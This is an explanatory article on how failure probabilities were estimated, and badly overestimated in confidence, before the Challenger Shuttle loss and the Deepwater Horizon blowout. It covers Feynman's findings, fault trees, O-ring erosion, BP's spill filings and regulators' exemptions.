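# Overconfident engineering risk estimates before major disasters

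## How failure probabilities are estimated and how an estimate can be tested

Before several major disasters, the organizations in charge stated or implied a chance of failure far below what later evidence supported. The best-known example is NASA's reusable spacecraft, the Space Shuttle. On 28 January 1986, on the programme's twenty-fifth launch, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman examined estimates of the Shuttle's risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. He found that people in and around NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle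 every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Both numbers are failure probabilities, meaning the chance that a system fails in a specified way, here per flight. Similar questions arise about the Deepwater Horizon oil well, the Fukushima nuclear plant and banks' trading losses in 2008, where the probabilities are per year or per trading day. The amount of evidence needed to overturn such an estimate depends largely on where the estimate came from.

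### Four ways to reach a number

The oldest way to estimate a failure probability is to count past failures. Feynman cites a count by Louis Ullian, the safety officer of the launch range, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. The count was relevant to the Shuttle because two large solid-fuel rockets, its boosters, helped lift it off the pad. Feynman left out the first few flights of each design, when engineers were still finding their mistakes, and thought 1 in 50 more reasonable. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and a vehicle with two boosters runs that risk twice on each flight. Every step after the count is a judgment about which past flights resemble the next one. NASA officials disputed the comparison with earlier rockets because those rockets had carried no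 crew.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. For the Shuttle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), they then ranked the worst cases as Criticality 1 if a failure threatened the crew or the vehicle, 2 if it threatened the mission, and 3 for anything less. An added R marked a part with a backup. The list is good for finding single parts on which everything depends, but it contains no probabilities. A part ranked 1 might fail once in fifty flights or once in a million. The National Academies' *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, part of an audit of NASA's methods after the accident, criticized this omission. NASA defined risk as a "chance" of loss but acknowledged that it did not formally estimate those chances. Instead, boards and managers approved written justifications.

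Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) adds the missing numbers. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA training course by Siriwardana, reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts usually answer these with two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with a first fault and traces what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 years, the alarm fails one time in ten, and the shut-off valve fails one time in twenty. If those failures are independent, a leak in which both safeguards fail should happen once in 20,000 years on average.

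A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Analysts join the faults with "gates". An AND gate means all the faults below it must happen, so their probabilities multiply if the faults are independent. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, so their probabilities add if they are small. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of faults that can cause the failure. Analysts typically calculate the probability of each minimal cut set and add the results.

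Siriwardana works through a small system with a tank, a pump, two check valves and two parallel lines, each with two line valves. Each line valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A failed valve blocks only its own line, so these valves stop the system only if at least one fails on each line. Four pairs of valves could do this, and the chance that both valves in a given pair fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

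| What has to fail | Chance, per million |
|---|---|
| Pump | 10 |
| First check valve | 1 |
| Second check valve | 1 |
| Tank | 0.1 |
| One valve on each line (four pairs, 1 per million each) | 4 |
| Whole system | 16.1 |

The total is about 1 in 62,000. The breakdown is often more useful than the total. Here the pump alone makes up over 60% of the risk, so a better pump would reduce it more than better valves would. The multiplication for the line valves holds only if they fail independently. A manufacturing defect shared by all four could block both lines at once (a common-cause failure), and the true risk would then be higher. The tree also includes only the faults that its analyst thought realistic. The first large reactor PRA was *The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American nuclear regulator (the NRC). A historian similarly writes that its odds were realistic only if the engineers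 had enough data and enough imagination to think of the important accident sequences.

Siriwardana lists four sources for the numbers at the bottom of the tree: past operation, tests, prediction from the parts of a component, and expert opinion. She gives each a rule-of-thumb "error factor", the multiple by which a number may be too high or too low. The factor is 3 for data on the same component in another launch vehicle and 15 for an undocumented judgment by a non-expert. With a factor of 15, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers a range from about 1 in 67 to 1 in 15,000.

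An estimate can also rest entirely on engineering judgment. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told a congressional committee in March 1986 that the agency had reached its probabilities by "engineering judgment in review of the design", because it did not feel it had the statistics. Such judgments can differ greatly. Feynman collected four estimates of the failure probability of the Shuttle's main engines: 1 in 100,000 from NASA management, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant.

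Feynman based his own figure for the shuttle's main engines on a count of past failures and a guess about future ones. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives one surprise per engine in 500 missions. Someone who thinks this estimate is too pessimistic can say which step is wrong, but they couldn't do that with Silveira's answer because it didn't include any steps.

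### A calculation, a target and an assurance

People use the word "estimate" for a calculated number, a design target and a manager's assurance, which causes a good deal of confusion. A calculation has inputs and steps that an outsider can check, as in the table above. A design target is the level of risk the builders are trying to reach, and they may set it before the machine exists. A safety assurance is any statement by a developer or operator that a risk is acceptably low, with or without a number.

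Silveira treated the first two as the same when he told the committee that the actual risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design ...". Ten to the minus 5 is 1 in 100,000. Setting an objective is not evidence that it has been met. The National Academies committee describes a US Air Force planning chart on which planned risk falls steadily as a programme matures, while actual risk lags behind and stays above the plan most of the way. The gap need not be a problem, as long as nobody treats the planned risk as a measurement. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an opinion piece for the AI-safety institute by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, gives more recent figures second-hand. It puts NASA's limit for a single mission at a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches at closer to 1%.

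Assurances are harder to interpret. A NASA document from February 1985 stated that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The three also fail in different ways. If a calculated probability turns out to be far too low, investigators can look for the wrong input or the missing accident sequence. If a machine misses its target, its builders fell short of a goal but may never have made a forecast. An assurance without a number cannot be tested numerically and can only be compared with what the speaker knew at the time. The MIRI piece criticizes the lack of numerical estimates in AI, saying that its author knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of the risk left over after its precautions.

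### What 25 flights can show

If every flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Real flights differ from one another, so *p* is best read as an average. The formula gives these values for the Shuttle's first 25 launches:

| Risk per flight | Chance that the first 24 flights are all safe | Chance of one or more losses in 25 |
|---|---|---|
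| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 64% |

A loss within 25 flights is nearly 900 times as likely if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is right as it is if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right. How far the loss should change a person's view also depends on what they believed beforehand. A manager who was 99% sure of the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure a 1% chance should have concluded after the accident that the engineers' figure was about nine times as likely as his own. One disaster can therefore be strong evidence against a very low estimate. It is much weaker evidence on whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 25, because the same loss is only about 3 times as likely at 1 in 25.

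A success is much weaker evidence than a failure. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were likely under either estimate, so they favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1.

If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The bound is the probability *p* at which a record with no failures would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 24 safe flights the bound is 3/24, or 12.5%. A medical methods paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends the rule for samples above 30, but at 24 it is still close to the exact bound of 11.7%. Before the accident, then, the flight record alone could not exclude a risk of more than one loss in ten flights.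 To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one a day.

The figure of 1 in 8 is an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns against confusing the two. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast dye for X-rays without a serious reaction, where the old dye harmed 15 in 10,000. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%. But what doctors know about the old dye is relevant too, and a calculation that starts from that knowledge gives a best estimate of 0.022%, about eighty times lower than the limit. NASA's managers were likewise entitled to use knowledge from outside the 24 flights. For boosters, the obvious source was the record of earlier rockets, which pointed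 to a risk of a few in a hundred.

Troubles and near misses, events that could have become a disaster but did not, can also be used to test an estimate before a loss occurs. Feynman conceded that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, a reasonable number of flights would show only successes. If it were much higher, flights should also show troubles and near misses, as NASA's earlier flights had.

### Overconfidence, bad luck and hindsight

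Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an engineer gives each of 200 valves a 10% chance of failure and about 20 fail, the engineer is well calibrated. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme, or ranges narrower, than the evidence supports. In the same example, the engineer would be overconfident if 60 valves failed, or if they had insisted that between 19 and 21 would fail without evidence for so narrow a range. Both are easiest to assess over a long series of estimates, but a single disaster provides only one.

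Bad luck and bad estimates are therefore easy to confuse. If everyone at NASA had agreed on a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle within the 25 flights up to and including Challenger's last would have been 22%, so the loss would have been no reason to call the estimate wrong. Luck can also hide a bad estimate for years. Feynman compared NASA's reliance on earlier successes to Russian roulette, where a safe first shot is little comfort for the next. With one bullet in six chambers, the first shot is safe 83% of the time, so surviving it is very weak evidence that the gun is unloaded.

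Hindsight makes estimates harder to judge. After a disaster, everyone knows which of the many warnings mattered, so the outcome looks more predictable than it was, and a sensible estimate followed by bad luck can look foolish. Disasters also draw attention to the estimates that failed, while those that held get little notice. The fairest test of an old estimate is whether it was consistent with what its makers could have known at the time. The failures of earlier rockets were on record before Challenger flew, so anyone defending an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle's boosters already had to explain why that record did not apply to them.

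## Challenger and the estimate of 1 in 100,000

NASA's distrust of calculated risk began during Apollo, the 1960s moon-landing programme. Haggai Cohen, the agency's deputy chief engineer in those years, told IEEE Spectrum that NASA hired General Electric to do a full probabilistic risk assessment of landing a man on the moon and returning him to Earth. General Electric put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's Administrator thought the number could do irreparable harm if it became public, and ended the work. Cohen was recalling this some twenty years later, but Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told Congress much the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* (1986), Silveira called the Apollo results "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

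Apollo crews landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six landings would have been about 1 in 10 million. General Electric's estimate was therefore far too pessimistic for the missions that flew, though it may have been more accurate for the design the company studied. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, credits the success to an intense safety effort after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts. He argues that the success then seemed to justify doing without PRA, and that NASA continued this practice with the Shuttle.

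The Shuttle's designers worked largely without failure probabilities. In 1969 a NASA task group said it was desirable for the Shuttle to protect its passengers as well as a commercial jet does. In the early 1970s the President, Congress and the budget office were sceptical of the programme, so NASA needed to promise high reliability to keep its funding. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum that some people at NASA "began to confuse desire with reality" and based their risk assessments on the level of risk they thought acceptable.

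NASA's Johnson Space Center gave a more technical reason in 1985. It said that verifying a reliability figure statistically would take an impractical number of tests. That is true of 1 in 100,000, but a few hundred trials are enough to reveal a risk of 1 in 50. Having decided against using probabilities, NASA also didn't collect much of the data needed to estimate them. For example, it kept no running-time meters on Shuttle components, because keeping the records would have been expensive and burdensome.

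### The studies for Galileo

NASA had to produce numbers anyway because it planned to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter, from a Shuttle. Galileo drew its electricity from plutonium, and a presidential directive required the White House to examine the safety of any launch of nuclear material. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon, had to estimate the odds of an accident that would scatter the plutonium. IEEE Spectrum quotes three of the studies that followed.

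In a study published between 1979 and 1982, the J. H. Wiggins Company found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract objected that some of those motors were 10 to 20 years old. It made an "engineering judgment" that each Shuttle booster would fail once in 1,000 launches, and added an alternative of 1 in 10,000 to allow for improvements made for carrying a crew. Wiggins put the chance of losing a Shuttle during launch between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, largely repeating what the committee had told it to assume.

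Better design and inspection were fair reasons to expect a failure rate below the historical one, but 1 in 1,000 is 17 to 29 times lower than that rate, and 1 in 10,000 is 170 to 290 times lower. Teledyne Energy Systems, which reviewed the Wiggins report for the Air Force in 1983, found "no quantitative justification at all" for the change and suspected that the sponsor had ordered it. Teledyne reanalysed the launch data and estimated the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

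The figure of 1 in 100,000 appears in Johnson Space Center's 1985 analysis. The analysts went through the failure-mode worksheets and gave each failure a probability level. They chose level 2 for a fracture in a booster's casing or in the joints between its segments. The number came from a separate table, which defined level 2 as "remote", a hazard so unlikely that one could assume it would never happen, and gave it a value of 1 in 100,000. It covered only one kind of failure. If a hundred different failures each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the vehicle, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

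The nuclear safety panel disagreed with NASA's estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported that, weeks before Challenger's last launch, the panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on the record of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member, testified that the panel "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as 1 in 100,000. Even 1 in 1,000 was far lower than the record suggested. At that rate, 1,903 launches would produce about two failures, whereas the rates Wiggins found would produce between 32 and 56.

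Silveira defended NASA's figure before two House subcommittees on 4 March 1986. He called even 1 in 1,000 "probably a little pessimistic", and objected that the calculations ignored advances in design and the extra safety margins of rockets that carry crews. He said NASA had built the boosters to its design objective of 1 in 100,000. He testified five weeks after the accident, when NASA had lost one Shuttle in 25 launches and a booster was the leading suspected cause. Jones, however, writes that managers testified to the 1 in 100,000 figure before the accident.

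### One number for four different risks

Feynman came across the same figure twice more. In a lecture on his work for the commission, he described asking three engineers and a manager at NASA's Marshall centre to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail (Feynman, 1987). The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Mr Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he gave the reliability as "100 percent", then "minus epsilon" (a tiny amount), and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000. Ullian, the range safety officer, told Feynman that senior NASA officials had used 1 in 100,000 as the chance of losing a whole Shuttle.

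| Who gave 1 in 100,000 | What it covered | A rival estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | Fracture of a booster's casing or joints | About 1 in 100 for any booster failure (Teledyne) |
| Silveira, 1986 | Failure of a booster | 1 in 1,000 (nuclear safety panel) |
| Lovingood, 1986 | Failure of a flight because of the main engines | About 1 in 200 (Marshall engineers) |
| Senior officials, to Ullian | Loss of a Shuttle | About 1 in 100 (Ullian) |

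These figures cannot all be right. A Shuttle could be lost if its boosters, its engines or any of many other parts failed, so the risk to the whole vehicle had to be higher than the risk from any one of them. The most likely explanation is that people at NASA used 1 in 100,000 to mean "negligible".

In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman also pointed out that NASA officials contradicted themselves. They rejected Ullian's method of estimating the risk from the history of earlier rockets, yet they justified their confidence by saying that crewed flights had "historically" been very successful.

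### The "safety factor of three"

Challenger was lost because hot gas leaked through a joint in its right booster. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments. The rings were about a quarter of an inch thick and 37 feet around. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster bowed its walls outward and opened the joint slightly, so the rubber had to spring out and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers discovered this before the Shuttle first flew. According to Feynman, they asked the rubber's manufacturer for advice, and it replied that O-rings were not meant for such a use.

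On several flights, hot gas eroded a primary ring or blew past it ("blow-by"). In January 1985 the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman thought this a strange use of the term "safety factor". Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load so that it can survive unexpected loads and hidden flaws. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Thiokol had not designed the O-rings to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others, so nobody could be confident that the next erosion would not be three times as deep.

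Deeper erosion had already happened. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the audit of NASA's methods after the accident, gives the depth of the January 1985 erosion as 0.038 inches. On a flight that April, a primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches, more than four times as deep and beyond the 0.15 inches at which experiments showed that a ring would fail to seal. That ring was in the joint at the booster's nozzle, not a field joint, and the backup ring held. In July a Thiokol engineer warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup worked.

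NASA's failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) listed the field joint as Criticality 1 rather than 1R, which was for parts with a redundant backup. NASA's managers and Thiokol still treated the joint as if it had two working seals, because on some flights the backup seal had held after the primary failed.

Officials also relied on a mathematical model of the erosion. Feynman found that its formula for how much rubber the heat removed came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others half of it, so this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted unsurprising. Nobody could predict the strength of the gas jet, because it depended on holes in the joint's putty.

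He found margins shrinking in the main engines too. NASA had originally followed the aviation regulator's practice of certifying an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. After tests found cracked turbine blades in a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, without the factor of two. The crack could have formed well before that limit, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds.

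### The night before the launch

Cold rubber springs back slowly. After the January 1985 flight, when the joints were at 53°F, a review concluded that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. The forecast for Challenger's launch implied joints at 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. Thiokol and NASA staff discussed the problem in a three-hour teleconference on the night of 27 January 1986, according to course notes from the University of Waterloo.

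A Thiokol engineer warned in a chart that cold O-rings would take longer to seal, and that if they took too long, the backup ring might not seal either. The engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. By Feynman's account, people at Marshall called this advice appalling and asked them to reconsider. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch, though the engineers had not changed their minds.

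The limit of 53°F was simply the coldest launch so far, and the engineers could not show how much the risk rose below it. The University of Waterloo notes use the case to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. The flight records reproduced by the National Research Council show why. Seven earlier flights had heat effects, erosion or blow-by in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Anyone who looks only at those seven sees trouble in both cool and warm weather. The pattern is much clearer with the trouble-free flights included:

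| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble would be about 1 in 250.

The National Research Council used these records to illustrate how NASA might have calculated the risk at 31°F. It considered one sequence of failures in a single field joint, and estimated the chance of each step given the steps before it:

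| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | 95% |
| Gas blows past the eroded ring | 29% |
| The gas erodes the backup ring | 29% |
| The eroded backup fails | Unknown |

The chance of the first three steps happening together in any one joint is about 8%. The chance of the last step, the failure of an eroded backup ring, was unknown because no backup ring had failed before Challenger. If an eroded backup ring fails one time in four, the chance that at least one of the six field joints fails is about 11%. Under the same assumption, the committee's 90% interval runs from 1.0% to 11.8%. The interval is wide partly because the committee had to extend the temperature trend 22 degrees below the coldest launch on record.

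By the same calculation, the risk at 31°F could be as low as NASA's 1 in 100,000 only if an eroded backup ring failed no more than about once in 48,000 times. The committee based its estimate of how often gas reached the backup ring on just two cases.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose 1989 paper is the basis of the Waterloo notes, analyzed the same 23 flights more fully. They estimated that a catastrophic field-joint failure had at least a 13% chance of occurring at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced that minimum to about 2%. Hoadley also sat on the National Research Council committee, so the two analyses are not independent. Both also benefited from hindsight, since by then everyone knew which joint to study and that temperature mattered.

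Even with a 13% risk of failure, Challenger would probably have survived the launch. The cold helps to explain why the joint failed that day, but it doesn't account for the error in the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Even in mild weather, a 2% risk from the field joints alone is 2,000 times that estimate.

### Engineers, managers and the use of the number

Feynman's appendix includes four estimates of the risk of main engine failure. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, ten times management's figure. Marshall engineers estimated 1 in 300, over thirty times Rocketdyne's figure. (In his lecture, Feynman remembered the Marshall figure as about 1 in 200.) The two groups of engineers therefore disagreed with each other more than Rocketdyne's engineers disagreed with management. Challenger is often told as a story of engineers who knew the risk and managers who did not,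 which fits the night before the launch fairly well but fits these estimates less well.

Job titles also don't reliably predict the estimates. Silveira was NASA's chief engineer, and Lovingood had trained as an engineer before he became a manager. The booster estimates divide more clearly by method. Ullian and Teledyne started from the record of past failures and arrived at about 1 in 100, while Johnson Space Center and Silveira relied on judgments about the design and arrived at 1 in 100,000.

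Overconfidence varied across NASA. Feynman judged the checking of the Shuttle's flight software as being of the highest quality. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and engineers treated any error found at that stage as very serious.

It is harder to tell whether anyone at NASA based decisions on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. The most direct evidence that they did is Ullian's account, which Feynman relayed in his lecture. Ullian had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. His own estimate of 1 in 100 was high enough to justify them, but senior officials cited 1 in 100,000 to argue that they were unnecessary. The boosters did carry charges, and the range safety officer fired them after Challenger broke up. Feynman also blamed management's confidence for encouraging ordinary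 citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner; Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among the seven people who died.

However, Johnson Space Center wrote in 1985 that NASA had decided early on not to use probabilities to design the Shuttle. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) likewise described NASA's methods as "largely qualitative". The committee found that the written justifications for flying with critical parts served to defend the existing design, and that NASA made little effort to remove the possible failures. The arguments over the O-rings were about erosion depth, earlier flights and temperature rather than probabilities.

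Feynman wrote that the managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

Jones argues that the decisive error came much earlier. Because NASA did not calculate risk, he says, it chose a design with no crew escape system and with the crew compartment beside the boosters. The Galileo studies don't show whether an early PRA would have prevented this, because the design was already fixed when Wiggins began to publish in 1979. But a calculation would have helped only if NASA had been willing to accept an unwelcome result, and the committee overseeing Wiggins replaced the historical failure rate with one at least 17 times lower.

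## Deepwater Horizon and the spill BP called unlikely

Unlike NASA, whose estimate of 1 in 100,000 other people could at least dispute, BP never gave a numerical risk estimate for the Macondo well, which it drilled in nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well (a blowout), and the drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists 11 deaths and 17 injuries. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to find the causes, and in January 2011 it called the spill the largest in American history.

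### What BP told the regulator

To get permission to drill, BP submitted its *Initial Exploration Plan* in February 2009 to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then regulated offshore oil. MMS approved it six weeks later. The plan said it was "unlikely that an accidental surface or subsurface oil spill would occur". It repeats nearly the same sentence under water quality, fisheries, fish habitat and seabirds, each time without a probability or a reason.

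BP did calculate that the work would emit 1,326.70 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it ranked the risk of hitting shallow gas in each layer as negligible, low or moderate. The only risk calculation it cited for oil was an earlier one by MMS of whether spilled oil would reach the coast. Parts of the plan read as if someone had pasted them from other filings. BP variously gave the distance to shore as 48, 49 and 190 miles, and elsewhere described the site as within ten miles of the coastline.

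BP also estimated that a worst-case blowout would release 162,000 barrels a day. Its spill plan for the whole Gulf already covered a blowout of 300,000 barrels a day, so BP certified that it could respond to the smaller one "to the maximum extent practicable."

The actual flow was well below that worst case. Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress, gives the government's estimate as 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the end. BP's claim that it could respond was the part that failed. The well leaked for 87 days. Of the 4.9 million barrels that came out, responders captured about 800,000 before they reached the Gulf. (A court later arrived at a lower total of more than 3 million barrels, according to E&P's *LLOG eyes Macondo block well*.)

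One weakness of the certificate was that it gave a flow rate but no duration. At 162,000 barrels a day, the well would have released about 14 million barrels in 87 days. The June 2009 edition of BP's plan for the Gulf gave a much smaller worst case for sites more than ten miles offshore, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Another BP leak* (2010). That worst case was a total of 177,400 barrels, which Macondo passed in about three days.

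A blowout scenario would have been the natural place to discuss how long a blowout might last, but BP wrote that the rules did not require one. According to Kunzelman and Pienciak (2010), operators had to supply a scenario if they wanted to install a "surface facility" in water deeper than 1,312 feet. BP said this term meant a production platform, not a rig drilling an exploratory well, and an MMS official agreed.

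BP's worst case also had little influence on the flow estimates the public heard after the leak began. On 24 April, BP and the Coast Guard announced a flow of up to 1,000 barrels a day. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft paper by the National Commission's staff, concluded that this figure apparently came from BP without supporting documentation. Four days later the official figure rose to 5,000, which seems to have come from a one-page note by a government scientist. He had judged the speed of the oil by eye and called his estimate very rough, but sent it to warn officials that 1,000 was too low.

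The estimate of 5,000 barrels a day remained official for a month. By mid-May, outside scientists had used BP's video of the leak to reach much higher estimates. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used a computer to track the billows in the plume and told Congress that the flow was about 50,000 barrels a day. Federal responders maintained that they had prepared for a much larger spill all along and that the low figures had not affected their work.

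### The exemption from environmental review

American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. The fullest study is an environmental impact statement, and a shorter one is an environmental assessment. An agency can skip both by granting a "categorical exclusion" if it has already decided that the type of activity does no significant harm. MMS gave BP's exploration plan a categorical exclusion.

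The exclusion was routine for exploration plans across the central and western Gulf, and it appears to date from guidelines written in 1978. It had exceptions for "relatively untested deep water" and for new or unusual technology, but BP had said it would use no such technology. MMS also had only 30 days by law to decide on a plan. But Alexander points out that MMS prepared environmental assessments for exploration plans in other regions.

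MMS justified such exclusions by citing its earlier studies, which assumed small spills and had found the effects of common operations negligible or non-existent. In an impact statement completed in April 2007 for its five-year leasing programme, MMS considered a spill of 1,500 barrels from a platform and one of 4,600 barrels from a pipeline, but it does not seem to have covered spills from exploratory wells. In a second statement that month, for lease sales in the Gulf, it took 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of any spill above 1,000 barrels.

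| Spill | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Platform spill in the MMS programme study | 1,500 |
| Most likely large spill in the MMS lease study | 4,600 |
| Blowout of an exploratory well in Mexican waters, 1979 | 3.5 million |
| Macondo, oil that reached the Gulf | 4.1 million |

The most likely size of a spill is a poor guide to the total harm, because the Macondo spill released as much oil as about 900 spills of 4,600 barrels. In the lease study, MMS estimated a greater than 99% chance of a spill above 10,000 barrels within 40 years and expected 11 to 13 of them. That is hard to reconcile with the nine spills above 1,000 barrels that it expected in the programme study, unless the two studies covered different sets of wells. MMS still did not analyze the effects of a spill above 10,000 barrels.

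Staged reviews made the gap easy to miss. In cases about Alaska, judges had accepted vague spill analysis at the leasing stage because better information would come later, when companies explored their tracts. In the central and western Gulf, MMS exempted that later stage from review and referred back to the earlier reviews.

Evidence of the risk was available before the spill. Plaintiffs in one of the Alaskan cases had cited the 1979 blowout, which was also in the Gulf. The New York Times (2010) found a warning in a 2000 environmental assessment for a Shell drilling operation that regaining control of a deepwater blowout could be a problem and might require capping the well on the seabed.

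### The decisions at the well

By April 2010, BP had found oil and wanted to seal the well until it could return to start production, a step called temporary abandonment. The weight of the drilling mud had been holding the oil and gas down. The crew was about to replace much of that mud with lighter seawater, so the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold back the oil and gas.

Halliburton, BP's cementing contractor, used cement foamed with gas. Foam makes cement lighter and so less likely to fracture weak rock, but it has to stay stable until the cement sets. The cement repeatedly failed tests in Halliburton's own laboratory. The National Commission wrote in *Lessons Learned*, part of its report, that Halliburton's managers let the job go ahead anyway, apparently without first making sure they had a good test result.

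Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* lists other warnings that, in the National Commission's view, BP did not weigh adequately. Drilling fluid had been leaking into the rock where the cement was to go, the volume of cement was low, and the crew had not first circulated mud all the way up from the bottom of the well. The Commission also thought BP should have run instruments down the well afterwards to check the cement, though they would have been of limited use at Macondo. The Commission's chapter on these decisions opens with the quotation "[we] will probably be fine and we'll get a good cement job".

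That "probably" does not seem to have been based on a formal comparison of the options. Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around* (2011) reproduces the Commission's criticism that those responsible at BP and the other companies had not formally analyzed how risky the alternatives were. MMS did not make up for this omission, because it had no detailed requirements for testing cement.

The next safeguard was the negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the oil and gas outside. If the cement is sound, nothing flows in and the pressure stays down. At Macondo the crew repeated the test several times, and the results indicated that the cement had failed, according to a National Academies committee. But BP's supervisors and the crew went on to the next step. The Commission suspected that leftover fluid had clogged the kill line, a side pipe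 into the well, which could have hidden the pressure there.

Oil & Gas Journal summarizes why they might have misread the test. MMS did not require it, and neither MMS nor the industry had a standard way to run or interpret it. BP and Transocean, which operated the rig and employed most of the people on it, had no internal procedure for the test either and did not formally train their staff in it. So nobody had written down beforehand which result would count as a failure. This made it much easier to explain away a bad reading, as NASA officials had done with the eroded O-rings.

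The crew could still have caught the problem as gas rose up the well. The Commission found that Transocean's staff monitored the well inadequately and then, in the first minutes of the blowout, failed to divert the mud and gas away from the rig. The closest thing to a risk assessment here was a survey commissioned by Transocean, which covered the Deepwater Horizon in mid-March. The reviewers rated the rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers also thought it highly likely that Transocean's front-line crews believed they knew all the hazards when they did not.

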